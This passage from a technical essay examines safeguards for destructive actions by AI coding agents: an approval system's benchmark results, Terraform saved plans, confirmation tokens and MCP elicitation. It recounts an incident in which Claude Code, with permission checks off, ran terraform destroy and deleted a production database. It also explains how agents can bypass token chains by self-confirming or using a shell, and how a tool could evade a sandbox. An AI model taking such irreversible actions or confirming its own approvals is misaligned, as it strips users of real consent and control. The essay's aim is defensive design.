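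Caper was compared with six existing systems, with the same inexpensive model acting as the agent each time. Five of the six decide from text alone. The sixth, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo them.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Five text-based systems | 14.8–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
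| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The large gap on YoloFS-Ext is partly due to the test's design, which hides the harm where a text-based system can't detect it. SABER is a fairer comparison, although Wu and colleagues revised its scoring rules after finding false positives. Caper has the lowest rate of harm under the original rules too, at 9.0%. When Wu and colleagues replaced Auto Mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, the rate of harm on SABER fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, a smaller difference than the one in the table.

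Caper's lead disappears on destructive operations. On SABER's data destruction tasks, 14.3% ended in harm with Caper and 13.0% with Auto Mode. On file-system destruction tasks, 10.6% ended in harm with Caper and 8.5% with CARE, a system based mainly on fixed rules. Each gap is about one task, so these are ties. Caper still does better than no approval, with which 27.3% of data destruction tasks and 14.9% of file-system destruction tasks ended in harm. Its overall lead comes mostly from preventing other harms, such as leaked information and code tampering.

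To isolate the value of the effects report, Wu and colleagues gave the same approver different kinds of evidence on YoloFS-Ext. They repeated the comparison with a weaker model as approver.

| What the approver sees | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and effects report | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
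| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and effects report (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Caper without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Weaker approver, full conversation | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker approver, conversation and report | 33.3% | 4.9% |

The report's clearest benefit is fewer false alarms. It cuts the share of harmless commands that the approver blocks from more than half, which would be unbearable in daily use, to one in a hundred.

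The effect on harm is less certain. With the full conversation, harm falls from 17.6% to 7.8%, but that is a difference of ten tasks, and effects that a model predicts by reading the code reduce harm at least as much. With the weaker approver, harm rises slightly, so a good report evidently doesn't make up for an approver that can't judge it.

Another odd result is that the approver does better when it sees only the command and the report than when it also sees the whole conversation. The approver may find reasons in the conversation to excuse an effect that looks plainly wrong by itself. The user never asks for the hidden damage in the test set, so the results can't show what would happen if the user had asked for the deletion. Without the conversation, an approver couldn't tell that the user had asked for it.

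Caper makes the agent safer, but the agent finishes fewer tasks. On SABER, it completed 57.4% of tasks safely with no approval step and 48.6% with Caper, which led it to decline or pause more often. The delay is modest, with a decision typically taking 3.2 seconds. The sandbox adds half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither test set contains an attacker who adapts to Caper. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and do no damage there, delay the damage, or spread it over several commands that look harmless.

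A deletion at a hosting provider is harder to handle because restoring a container does not restore a remote disk. In the PocketOS case, the network block would have stopped the request. The report would have shown an attempted connection, which is suspicious in a staging task, but not what was on the disk. The block would also have stopped a deletion that the user wanted.

Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a recording proxy, a program that logs the request and returns a placeholder answer. In the PocketOS case, the log would have shown the approver only the deletion command and a bare identifier, which is no more than a confirmation prompt would have shown.

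## Saved plans in Terraform

A Terraform user can save a preview as a file, and a later command carries out only the changes in that file. EC2 and Kubernetes don't link their dry runs to the real run in this way. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, intends saved plans mainly for automated pipelines, but an agent with a shell can use the same commands.

### Configuration, state and real infrastructure

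A Terraform configuration is a set of text files that describe what infrastructure should exist, such as a network, two servers and a database. Terraform also keeps a state, a file that records which real object at the cloud provider belongs to which entry in the configuration. For example, the disk vol-01 might belong to the entry `aws_ebs_volume.test_import`. By default, the state file is named `terraform.tfstate` and is stored in the project's main folder, according to HashiCorp's reference page *local*. Teams can also keep the state in shared storage.

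To make a plan, Terraform reads the current settings of the objects listed in the state, compares them with the configuration, and proposes changes that would make them match. The result depends heavily on what the state contains:

| In the configuration | In the state | Real object | What Terraform proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Exists | An update or a replacement if the settings differ, otherwise nothing |
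| Yes | Yes | Somebody deleted it by hand | Create it again |
| No | Yes | Exists | Delete it |
| Yes | No | Exists | Create a duplicate |
| No | No | Exists | Nothing, because Terraform doesn't look for it |

If the state file is missing, Terraform proposes to build everything again, even if all of it is already running. A clean-up that uses another system's state file can delete that system.

### Plan, show, apply

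Suppose the team manages the three disks from the dry-run example with Terraform. The developer asks the agent to remove the two test disks. The agent deletes their entries from the configuration and runs `terraform plan -out=tfplan`. Terraform prints a list of changes, which in shortened form looks like this:

```
# aws_ebs_volume.test_import will be destroyed
# aws_ebs_volume.load_test_2 will be destroyed

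Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 2 to destroy.
```

Terraform also saves the plan in the file `tfplan`. Both disks still exist at this point. Without `-out`, Terraform prints the same list but saves nothing. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* calls this a speculative plan and advises users to check the final plan again before applying it.

People can't read the plan file directly, so the next command is `terraform show tfplan`, which prints it as text. With `-json`, the command prints JSON that programs can read, including a list of actions for each object. A script can search those lists for `delete` and stop the run if it finds one.

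That search catches deletions that the user's request doesn't mention. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the user changes one input value, a secret key. Terraform can't update the affected object in place, so the plan contains the actions `delete` and `create`. The object in the tutorial is only a randomly generated name, but the same two actions on a database would replace it with an empty one.

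The plan file also contains secrets. Terraform hides values marked as sensitive when it prints a plan, but stores them as plain text in the file and its JSON version. If an agent reads the JSON to look for deletions, any passwords there become part of the model's input.

Finally, `terraform apply tfplan` deletes the two disks. It rejects planning options, such as a different target, because the plan file already contains the results of those choices. The file also contains a copy of the configuration, so if the agent edits the configuration after the developer has read the plan, the edit has no effect on this run.

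### Which commands ask for approval

According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform asks for approval in some cases and not in others:

| Command | What it carries out | Does Terraform ask first? |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform apply` | A new plan | Yes |
| `terraform apply -auto-approve` | A new plan | No |
| `terraform apply -input=false` | Nothing, because it needs approval but can't ask | No |
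| `terraform apply tfplan` | The saved plan | No |

Plain `terraform apply` already links the approval to an exact list of changes. Terraform makes a new plan, prints it, waits for the word "yes", and carries out that plan. A saved plan can also be reviewed hours later, on another machine, or by someone other than the person who runs the command.

An agent might run `terraform plan`, show the developer the planned changes, receive approval, and then run `terraform apply -auto-approve`. The second command makes a new plan and carries it out, although nobody has read it. If anything changed in between, the new plan may include deletions that the first did not. HashiCorp recommends that people who use `-auto-approve` make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform, but changes made through Terraform can cause the same problem.

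Terraform applies a saved plan, even one that deletes resources, without asking for confirmation because it "interprets the act of passing the plan file as the approval", according to HashiCorp. The tutorial's sample output shows the prompt "Do you really want to destroy all resources?" after the user passes a saved plan to `terraform apply`. The reference page and a note in the same tutorial contradict this, so users shouldn't rely on being asked to confirm.

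The rule makes sense in a pipeline that passes on a plan only after an engineer has reviewed it. But the plan file specifies what will happen, not who agreed to it, so Terraform can't check whether anyone reviewed the plan. An agent can run both commands itself, and Terraform will treat its plan the same as one that engineers have reviewed.

### How Terraform detects a stale plan

A saved plan can become outdated while it waits for approval. Terraform checks for this using two fields in the state, the lineage and the serial. The lineage is a random identifier that Terraform generates when it creates a state and then keeps. The serial is a number that increases each time Terraform saves a changed version of the state. According to a reply to coolbreeze in *Importance of 'lineage' in Terraform state file*, the lineage distinguishes a newer version of the same state from an unrelated state.

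The plan file records the state's lineage and serial. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the contributor apparentlymart wrote that `terraform apply` fetches the latest state and compares its lineage and serial with those in the plan. If either differs, Terraform refuses to run the plan.

In the disk example, this could go as follows:

| Time | Event | Serial in the state | Serial in the agent's plan |
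|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent saves a plan to delete vol-01 and vol-02 | 41 | 41 |
| 10:05 | The developer reads the plan and approves it | 41 | 41 |
| 10:10 | A colleague uses Terraform to attach vol-02 to a new server | 42 | 41 |
| 10:15 | The agent runs `terraform apply tfplan` and Terraform refuses | 42 | 41 |

Terraform rejects the plan with the error "Saved plan is stale", which in this case protects the colleague's disk. If the lineage differs, Terraform instead reports that the plan does not match the given state. This could happen if someone applied a plan made for staging to production.

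Two applies that start at the same moment could both pass the check before either raises the serial. Terraform prevents this by locking the state, as apparentlymart explains in *Terraform state schema*. The user can turn off locking with `-lock=false`, which HashiCorp describes as dangerous.

The check also rejects a plan when the change to the state has nothing to do with it. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, points out that a plan also goes stale after an operation that changes only Terraform's records, such as importing an existing object. A GitLab user reports in *Stale plan race condition on main pipeline after merge with scheduled pipeline* that an approved plan can fail because a scheduled check for outside changes has updated the state first. An apply that finds nothing to change should leave the serial unchanged, and it did in kansberry's test. But kansberry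 was still getting the stale-plan error, and the thread ends without an explanation.

After a false alarm, someone has to make a new plan and read it. Terraform has no command to compare it with the old one, although a user can print both as text and compare them. An agent that receives the error will probably make a new plan and apply it, since that is the usual fix. The developer approved the old plan, but Terraform will still apply the new one.

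### Changes made outside Terraform

The serial tracks only changes to the state. Suppose that at 10:10 the colleague uses the cloud console to restore a backup onto vol-02, as in the dry-run example. The state stays at serial 41, so at 10:15 the lineage and serial both match and Terraform deletes the disk.

A new plan would not have helped in this case. Terraform would have read the disk's settings again, so it would have detected if the disk had grown or disappeared. But it doesn't examine the data on the disk, so it would have proposed the same deletion.

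A plan can be outdated from the start if it was made with `-refresh=false`. This option makes planning faster because Terraform skips reading the real objects and relies on the state alone. HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. According to *When the API doesn't recognize the object ID during `Update()`*, a discussion among developers who extend Terraform, users typically choose this option for large configurations that take too long to read each time. Such a plan still passes the check on lineage and serial, because the check doesn't involve the real infrastructure.

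The same discussion covers the case where somebody deletes an object by hand after Terraform reads it but before Terraform updates it. The update then fails partway through an approved plan.

### Blanks in the plan and runs that stop halfway

A saved plan may also be missing some values. A cloud provider sets some values, such as a server's identifier, only when it creates the object, and the plan shows these as "(known after apply)". Cloud Posse, which publishes Terraform components, gives the example of a new server that will receive traffic from a load balancer. The plan can't include the server's IP address, so the approver agrees to the change without seeing all of its details.

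Terraform fills in a plan's unknown values during the apply. It does this through a provider, a plugin that turns planned changes into API requests. *Does a framework resource plan modifier run multiple times like a validator?* explains that Terraform calls the provider to plan each change twice during an apply. The second call comes after approval, when the values from earlier steps are known. If the second plan would replace an object that the approved plan only updates, Terraform stops with an error. A reviewer may therefore approve an update without seeing a setting's new value, but that value can't turn the update into a deletion.

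Blanks matter less when the plan only deletes things, because the objects already exist and the state contains their identifiers. A bigger problem is a run that stops halfway. By default, Terraform carries out up to ten of a plan's operations at a time, and any of them can fail. Suppose AWS deletes vol-01 but rejects the request to delete vol-02. Terraform doesn't restore vol-01. It records the deletion in the state, which raises the serial to 42, so the agent can't run the same plan again. The agent has to make a new plan for vol-02, which the developer should read, because whatever blocked the deletion may be a good reason to keep the disk.

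### CloudFormation change sets

CloudFormation is AWS's counterpart to Terraform. Its configuration is called a template, and its version of a saved plan is a change set, which the user creates, reviews and then executes in a separate step.

An ordinary change set compares the new template with the last one deployed, so it ignores drift, meaning changes that somebody made to the real infrastructure by hand. Terraform's plans handle drift better because Terraform normally reads the real objects first. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which compare the new template, the old template and the real infrastructure. The user has to request this mode.

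In an example from AWS, an engineer uses the console during an outage to raise the memory of a Lambda function, a small program that AWS hosts, to 512 MB. The next template sets it to 256 MB. A drift-aware change set shows that deploying the template would cut the function's memory, while an ordinary one compares only the templates. AWS makes the comparison when the user creates the change set, so the review can't include later manual changes.

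If a deployment that uses a drift-aware change set fails, CloudFormation restores the infrastructure to its actual state before the deployment, whereas Terraform leaves the completed changes in place. This rollback works well for a memory setting but is much less useful for a deleted database, because CloudFormation can create a new database but can't recover the lost rows without a backup.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

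Alexey Grigorev's accident with Claude Code on February 26, 2026, shows the danger of automatic approval when Terraform is using the wrong state. Grigorev teaches Terraform and founded DataTalks.Club, a community with free courses on data and machine learning. That evening he was moving a new project's website to AWS. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that Claude Code advised him to keep the project separate from the DataTalks.Club course platform, but he added it to the platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

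Claude Code ran `terraform plan`, which proposed creating about a hundred resources. Grigorev had expected five or six, he says in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He had recently changed computers and thought the state was in shared storage, but it was still on his old machine. Terraform had an empty state on the new laptop, so it proposed building the whole course platform again.

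Grigorev had no time to work this out before the changes began. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs commands, but some developers prefer to let it work alone to save time, as Nolan (2026) notes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Grigorev had switched off the permission checks, and the agent had already started `terraform apply`. By the time he cancelled it, Terraform had created some of the duplicates.

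Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. He recalls telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder from his old computer, copied the archive to the new laptop and told the agent where it was so it could compare the resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the production state it contained replaced the new state, and Grigorev didn't notice.

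The agent then had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one by one. It proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state, on the grounds that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. Before the swap, that would have been reasonable. Grigorev's accounts of his own part differ slightly. He writes in his post that the idea seemed logical, so he did not stop the agent, while in the interview he remembers thinking "Let's nuke it".

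The command ran with automatic approval at about 11 p.m. It deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the network, the load balancers and the servers that ran the platform. When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent replied that it was gone. Development and production shared a single state, so one command covered both.

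AWS had deleted the automatic backups together with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. The support team found a copy that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table that stored course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

### Would a saved plan have prevented it?

Before the agent unpacked the archive, the state contained only the resources from the cancelled apply. If the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates at that point, the plan would have listed only those resources, and applying it straight away would have done what Grigorev wanted.

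If the agent had applied the same plan after unpacking the archive, Terraform would have rejected it with an error. Terraform had created the state on the new laptop from nothing, so that state's lineage differed from the production state's. The error would have prevented at least that attempt from destroying the course platform.

Terraform normally makes the same comparison when someone deliberately replaces a state. Its command for this refuses to overwrite a state that has a different lineage unless the user adds `-force`, according to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*. Unpacking an archive doesn't run that command, so nothing compared the two files before one replaced the other.

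A plan saved after the swap would have given no protection. It would have recorded the lineage and serial of the production state, which would have matched the file in the folder. Terraform would then have deleted the platform without asking for confirmation. An agent that hit the lineage error with its first plan could easily have caused this deletion by making a new plan and applying it.

In that case, only someone reading the plan could have prevented the deletion. Grigorev might well have noticed the problem. He had seen at once that a hundred new resources were far too many, and a plan to destroy the whole platform would also have been much longer than a list of leftovers from a cancelled run. But he expected a list of deletions, and the duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so an entry such as `aws_db_instance.courses` (an invented name) would look the same for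 either. To tell them apart, he would have had to compare identifiers or remember which duplicates Terraform had created, late in the evening and in the middle of a clean-up. The plan would probably not have listed the automatic backups either, since AWS removed them as part of deleting the database.

He didn't need a saved plan to read the list, because `terraform destroy` prints it and waits for a "yes" unless automatic approval is on. He had agreed to the command, or at least not stopped it, but `terraform destroy` doesn't name any targets. The swap changed its effect from deleting the duplicates to deleting production.

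Grigorev has since added protections that don't depend on someone reading the plan carefully. Terraform now rejects any plan that would delete the database, and he has turned on AWS's own deletion protection. He points out that someone can still disable both from the command line, but not by accident. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control and has moved the state to shared storage. A reply in *Terraform state push* explains that Terraform treats a shared copy as authoritative, so a stray file on a laptop should no longer replace it.

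He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

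## Confirmation tokens and two-call deletion

Terraform can save plans only for infrastructure it manages, but a tool server can link a preview to a later deletion for anything it can delete. The server issues a confirmation token with the preview and rejects any deletion request that lacks the token.

### A deletion in two calls

Suppose the agent wants to delete vol-02, one of the leftover test disks from the dry-run example. It calls the tool as usual:

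```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "arguments": { "volume_id": "vol-02" }
}
```

The server looks up the disk and replies:

```json
{
  "status": "confirmation_required",
  "would_delete": {
    "volume_id": "vol-02",
    "name": "load-test-2",
    "last_write": "7 weeks ago",
    "latest_backup": "6 weeks ago"
  },
  "confirmation_token": "ct_9Qm4...",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T10:10:00Z"
}
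```

To go ahead, the agent repeats the call with the token:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "arguments": {
    "volume_id": "vol-02",
    "confirmation_token": "ct_9Qm4..."
  }
}
```

An agent that omits the token gets another preview, whereas an agent that omits EC2's `DryRun` parameter deletes the disk. The server that issues the token can also compare the second call with the first, which Neon's server can't do for its two-step migrations.

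The token has to be long and random. If the server numbered its tokens "confirm-1", "confirm-2" and so on, a model could guess the next one and skip the preview.

### What the server records

When it issues the token, the server stores a record of the first call. Each field protects against a different mistake:

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Operation | The agent gets a token for detaching a disk and uses it to delete the disk |
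| Exact arguments | The agent adds `delete_backups: true` to the second call |
| Target and its version | A colleague restores a backup onto vol-02 after the preview, and the agent deletes it |
| Caller | Another user's agent finds the token in a log and uses it |
| Expiry | A token in a month-old conversation still works |
| Single use | The agent empties an upload folder twice, and the second call removes new files |

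The target needs its own field because an argument may be a name. If somebody deletes the disk "load-test-2" and gives a new disk the same name, the arguments still match but refer to the new disk.

For a token `k`, the server stores this record and runs the deletion only if every condition holds:

```
record[k] = (op, H(args), target, ver, caller, expiry, used = no)

delete  ⇔  record[k] exists
        ∧  op′ = op
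        ∧  H(args′) = H(args)
        ∧  target′ = target
        ∧  ver(target, now) = ver
        ∧  caller′ = caller
        ∧  now < expiry
        ∧  used = no
```

The values marked with a prime come from the second call. `H` is a hash function, which turns the arguments into a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes. `args` excludes the token. The server has to put the arguments in a fixed order before hashing, because two JSON objects with the same content can list their fields in different orders.

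The server must check the token and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the second call could arrive together and both pass the check before the server marks the token as used.

The version is the hardest field to get right. Some AWS APIs already require a version for deletions, without using a confirmation token. For example, AWS's *DeleteAutomatedReasoningPolicyBuildWorkflow* documents a call that deletes a workflow in Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. The caller has to send the time of the last update it knows about, which serves as the version, so that AWS doesn't delete a workflow that somebody has changed since.

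For vol-02, the time of the last write would serve as a version. When the colleague restores a backup onto the disk, that time changes and the server refuses the second call, whereas Terraform's stale-plan check would have allowed the deletion. But a live customer database may receive a write every second, so its version would never match and nobody could delete it with a token. The developer then has to base the version on something that changes less often, such as whether a server is using the disk, and accept that the preview won't cover the newest rows.

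### Signed tokens

A stored record is awkward when a company runs many copies of its tool server, because the second call may reach a copy that doesn't have the record. The server can instead put the record inside the token and sign it:

```
p     = (op, H(args), target, ver, caller, expiry, n)
token = p ‖ MAC(K, p)

delete  ⇔  the MAC in the token equals MAC(K, p)
        ∧  op′ = op  ∧  H(args′) = H(args)
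        ∧  target′ = target  ∧  ver(target, now) = ver
        ∧  caller′ = caller  ∧  now < expiry
        ∧  n ∉ Used
```

`MAC` is a message authentication code, a short code computed from the data and a secret key `K` that only the servers have. If the agent changes "vol-02" to "vol-03" in the token, the code no longer matches. `n` is a random number that identifies the token.

The last condition still needs storage, because the servers have to share a list of used numbers and keep each one until its token expires. A strict version check often makes the list unnecessary, since a successful deletion removes or changes the target and the old version can't match again. A looser check, such as whether a disk is in use, still requires the list.

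### Idempotency keys and typed names

Developers also use the word "token" for an idempotency key, a value that the client creates so that the server can recognize a repeated request. The tool described in Glama's *aws_resource_delete*, from the company YawLabs, accepts one as `clientToken`, but it deletes the AWS resource on the first call with or without this value. Its reply contains a second token, `requestToken`, which identifies the deletion in progress and is not used to confirm it.

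A two-call deletion may also need protection against retries. Suppose the server deletes vol-02 but its reply gets lost. The client sends the second call again, the single-use check rejects it, and the agent can't tell whether the disk was deleted. The server should instead recognize the token and return the stored result. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes NSA guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP", so the server's author has to implement this.

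Some web dashboards make the user type a resource's name before deleting it. This forces a person to read the name, but an agent can copy it from the list of volumes into its first and only call. The name also never expires. Still, a server could require both the name and a token, because the name can catch a mistake that a token misses. An agent that believes vol-03 is the leftover disk "test-import" would send that name, and the server would refuse because vol-03 is called "customers-prod".

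| Value | Who creates it | What the first call does |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotency key | The client | Deletes the resource |
| Typed name | Whoever named the resource | Deletes the resource if the name matches |
| Confirmation token | The server | Returns a preview |

### AWS's chain of workflow tokens

A tool server for AWS's Cloud Control API, which InfoQ (2025) covered in August, made the most elaborate use of such tokens. The server let an agent create, read, update, delete and list more than 1,200 kinds of resource.

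Kevon Mayers, who designed the tokens, explains in AWS's *Flexibility to Framework* that MCP had no way to make an agent call tools in a fixed order. He wanted the order that a software pipeline has, where a failed test stops the release. His solution was for each tool to return a random token that the next tool requires. AWS Labs' *AWS Cloud Control API (CCAPI) MCP Server* lists the steps:

| Tool | Tokens it requires | Token it returns |
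|---|---|---|
| `check_environment_variables` | none | `environment_token` |
| `get_aws_session_info` | `environment_token` | `credentials_token` |
| `generate_infrastructure_code` | `credentials_token` | `generated_code_token` |
| `explain` | `generated_code_token` | `explained_token` |
| `run_checkov`, a security scan | `explained_token` | `security_scan_token` |
| `create_resource` | `credentials_token`, `explained_token`, `security_scan_token` | none |
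| `delete_resource` | `credentials_token`, `explained_token` | none |

The server keeps the tokens in memory, deletes them after use and loses them all when it restarts. An agent can't invent a token, because the server checks each one against its own store. AWS Labs guarantees that the server creates and updates resources with the same properties that the scanner checked. The guarantee doesn't cover deletions, for which AWS Labs promises an explanation and an "explicit confirmation".

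The tokens enforce the order of the calls, but they don't ensure that the user sees the explanation. AWS Labs therefore overstates the protection at `explain` when it claims that agents cannot bypass the security scans, credential checks or user explanations. The tool returns the explanation and the `explained_token` to the agent together. According to the description quoted in PolicyLayer's *explain*, the agent "MUST immediately display the returned explanation to user", but an agent that ignores this instruction still has a valid token and can call `delete_resource` at once.

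AWS Labs also promises "double confirmation" for every deletion. But the only requirements it lists for `delete_resource` are the two tokens, and the agent gets both by calling tools.

An agent can bypass the chain. AWS Labs warns that models may use the client's own `shell` or `aws` tool instead, and those tools require no tokens.

The server is now deprecated, according to a notice in the package's last release, which AWS Labs built in March 2026. AWS recommends replacing it with the AWS Infrastructure as Code server, which provides documentation, checks templates and helps with failed deployments. AWS gives no reason for the change in the notice, so the deprecation isn't evidence that the tokens failed.

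### Supabase's cost confirmation

Supabase, which hosts Postgres databases, uses a similar token in its official tool server to confirm spending. The release notes in NewReleases' *github supabase-community/supabase-mcp v0.3.0* describe the steps:

1. The agent calls `get_cost` and tells the user what a new project or branch will cost.
2. The agent calls `confirm_cost`, which the user must accept, and the server returns a confirmation ID.
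3. The agent passes the ID to `create_project` or `create_branch` as `confirm_cost_id`. Without it, the call fails.

The agent calls `confirm_cost` itself, like any other tool, so the second step doesn't by itself show that the user consented. The user can accept the call only if the client shows a confirmation prompt. Most of the clients that Yao and colleagues examined run tools without asking, and in such a client the agent receives the ID without the user's involvement. The tool's description, quoted in PolicyLayer's *confirm_cost*, starts with "Ask the user to confirm", but that too is an instruction to the model.

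In July 2026, Supabase's published tool list still included both cost tools. The list describes a required confirmation for creating a branch but none for `delete_branch` or `reset_branch`, although losing a branch's data could easily be worse than the charge for a new branch. Projects are safer because the server has no tool to delete them. Supabase also recommends read-only mode by default, which disables the branch tools and stops `execute_sql` from changing data.

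Supabase plans to let the server ask the user directly. In the announcement of the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, gives the cost of a new project and "a query that would delete data" as examples. He says this had been on the roadmap for a while but was difficult for a server that keeps no state between requests.

### A confirmation ID that lasts five minutes

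A community-built server for Supabase does use tokens for destructive operations. It rejects a high-risk query and puts a confirmation ID in the error message. To run the query, the agent calls the tool described in Glama's *confirm_destructive_operation* within five minutes:

```json
{
  "operation_type": "database",
  "confirmation_id": "...",
  "user_confirmation": true
}
```

The server then runs the original query from its own records. Of the three designs, this one links the two calls most tightly, because the agent can't change the table name after the preview. It doesn't protect rows that a colleague adds to the table during the five minutes.

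The link also makes it harder for the user to check what will be deleted. The second call doesn't contain the query, so a client that shows a confirmation prompt at this point can display only the ID. If the second call repeated the query, the prompt could show it, and the server could still compare it with the stored copy.

The agent fills in the `user_confirmation` field, although the name suggests a record of the user's decision. The default is false, so the agent has to change it to true, which a model that has already decided to delete something will readily do. The tool description includes an instruction to explain the risks and get the user's approval first, but the server can't check whether the agent did so.

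### Proof of a preview, not of consent

In all three designs, the server gives the token to the agent, which also knows the operation, the arguments and everything else the formula requires. The agent can therefore make both calls within a second, without involving the user. A valid token proves that the first call took place, but not that a person read the preview or agreed to the deletion.

Passing a value back through the model works well for tracking a half-finished task, but if the value is an approval, the model both requests permission and delivers it.

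The forced preview is still useful because, unlike a dry run, it can't be skipped. Before an agent can delete vol-03, it has to receive the details that may reveal its mistake.

To prove consent, the server needs one more condition:

```
delete  ⇔  (all conditions above)  ∧  approved(k)
```

The server may set `approved(k)` only after an answer arrives by a route that the agent can't use. Otherwise the agent could supply the approval itself, as it can with `user_confirmation: true`.

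### A question from the server

Through a feature called elicitation, an MCP tool server can bypass the model and send the client a question for the user. Before July 2026, the server did this by opening its own request to the client while the original call was still waiting. This was hard to do with many copies of a server running, because the copy that sent the question had to stay available until the user answered.

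The revision of July 28, 2026, replaced this with a repeated call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes how it works. The agent calls `delete_volume` with "vol-02", and the server ends the call with a question instead of a result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
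        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete load-test-2 (vol-02)? Last write: August 19. Latest backup: August 26.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["confirmed"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "(encrypted text)"
  }
}
```

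The client shows the question to the user. It then sends the original call again, with the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_volume",
    "arguments": { "volume_id": "vol-02" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirmed": true }
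      }
    },
    "requestState": "(encrypted text)"
  }
}
```

The second request has a new `id` because the protocol treats it as independent of the first. `requestState` serves as the confirmation token, but the client, not the model, carries it. In the protocol's Python SDK, the client handles the question and the repeated call internally and returns only the final result, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains. The exchange therefore appears to the model as a single call that took a while.

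A server can ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client, so the question never comes out of nowhere, as Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote when it released a draft of the revision.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three actions for the user's answer. "Accept" means that the user submitted the form, "decline" that the user refused, and "cancel" that the user closed the question without choosing. A user who leaves the "confirmed" box empty and clicks "Submit" still sends "accept", with `confirmed: false`, so a server that checks only the action would delete the disk. The server can also give the box a default value, which clients should pre-fill. With a default of true, the user could confirm the deletion with one click.

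The wording of a confirmation question matters as much as the wording of any other preview. Nuxt, a framework for building websites, has a kit for MCP servers that includes an example with the question "Permanently delete project" followed by the project's identifier. Much like the identifier in the PocketOS request, this gives the user little information about what would be deleted.

### How the state is protected

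The client holds `requestState` between the two calls and could change it. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives an example in which the server asks "Delete 3 files?" and stores this as readable text:

```json
{ "step": 1, "files": ["a", "b", "c"], "op": "delete" }
```

A malicious client sends back step 2 with the system file `/etc/passwd` in place of the three files. The server continues from step 2 as if the user had agreed, and deletes `/etc/passwd`.

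The specification therefore has servers treat the returned state as input from an attacker. If the state affects what the caller may do or which data the server touches, the server must protect it with a code like the MAC above and reject any state that fails the check. Servers should also include in the state the caller's identity, a short expiry, the method, and a fingerprint of the method's important arguments.

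Those recommendations cover most of the signed formula, but not the target's version or single use. According to the specification, the recommended fields don't guarantee single use, and servers that need it must enforce it themselves. Körbächer recommends enforcing single use for every destructive operation, even though this requires some permanent storage.

The Python kit's standard server does most of this without any settings. It encrypts the state and ties it to the caller, the tool and the arguments. By default, the state expires after 600 seconds, counted anew for each question. A few gaps remain:

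- If the caller hasn't logged in through a method that the kit can check, there is no caller to compare. This is common for servers on a user's own machine.
- The kit also has a low-level server, which doesn't protect the state until the developer turns protection on.
- Each running copy of the server creates its own key by default. If the repeated call reaches another copy, that copy rejects it with "Invalid or expired requestState". Nothing gets deleted, but the client has to start again.

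The kit can also tie an answer to the exact wording of the question if the developer declares the question in the standard way. This could also serve as a version check. If the question contains the date of the last write and a colleague restores a backup onto vol-02 before the user answers, the wording changes and the server sends the question again. The documentation advises against questions whose text changes from call to call, because the server may keep sending them until the client stops retrying, after ten rounds by default. The date of the last write is stable enough on an idle disk, but the exact time of the last write to a live database changes too often, so a developer would have to store a less precise value in the state.

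### When the client can't ask

The client declares on each request whether it supports elicitation. A server must not send a question to a client that doesn't, so it needs a fallback.

A careless server might delete the disk without asking; Körbächer recommends a clean refusal instead. django-stateless-mcp's *elicitation forms and confirmations*, the guide to a kit for Python web servers, distinguishes deletions from ordinary forms. If the client can't ask the user, a tool that creates a customer can take the details from the agent, but a tool that deletes a customer should do nothing.

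Falling back on a confirmation token for clients without elicitation would again let the agent confirm deletions it requested itself. But strictly refusing to delete makes the tool useless in those clients, and an impatient developer may then give the agent a shell and a credential, which is worse than either option.

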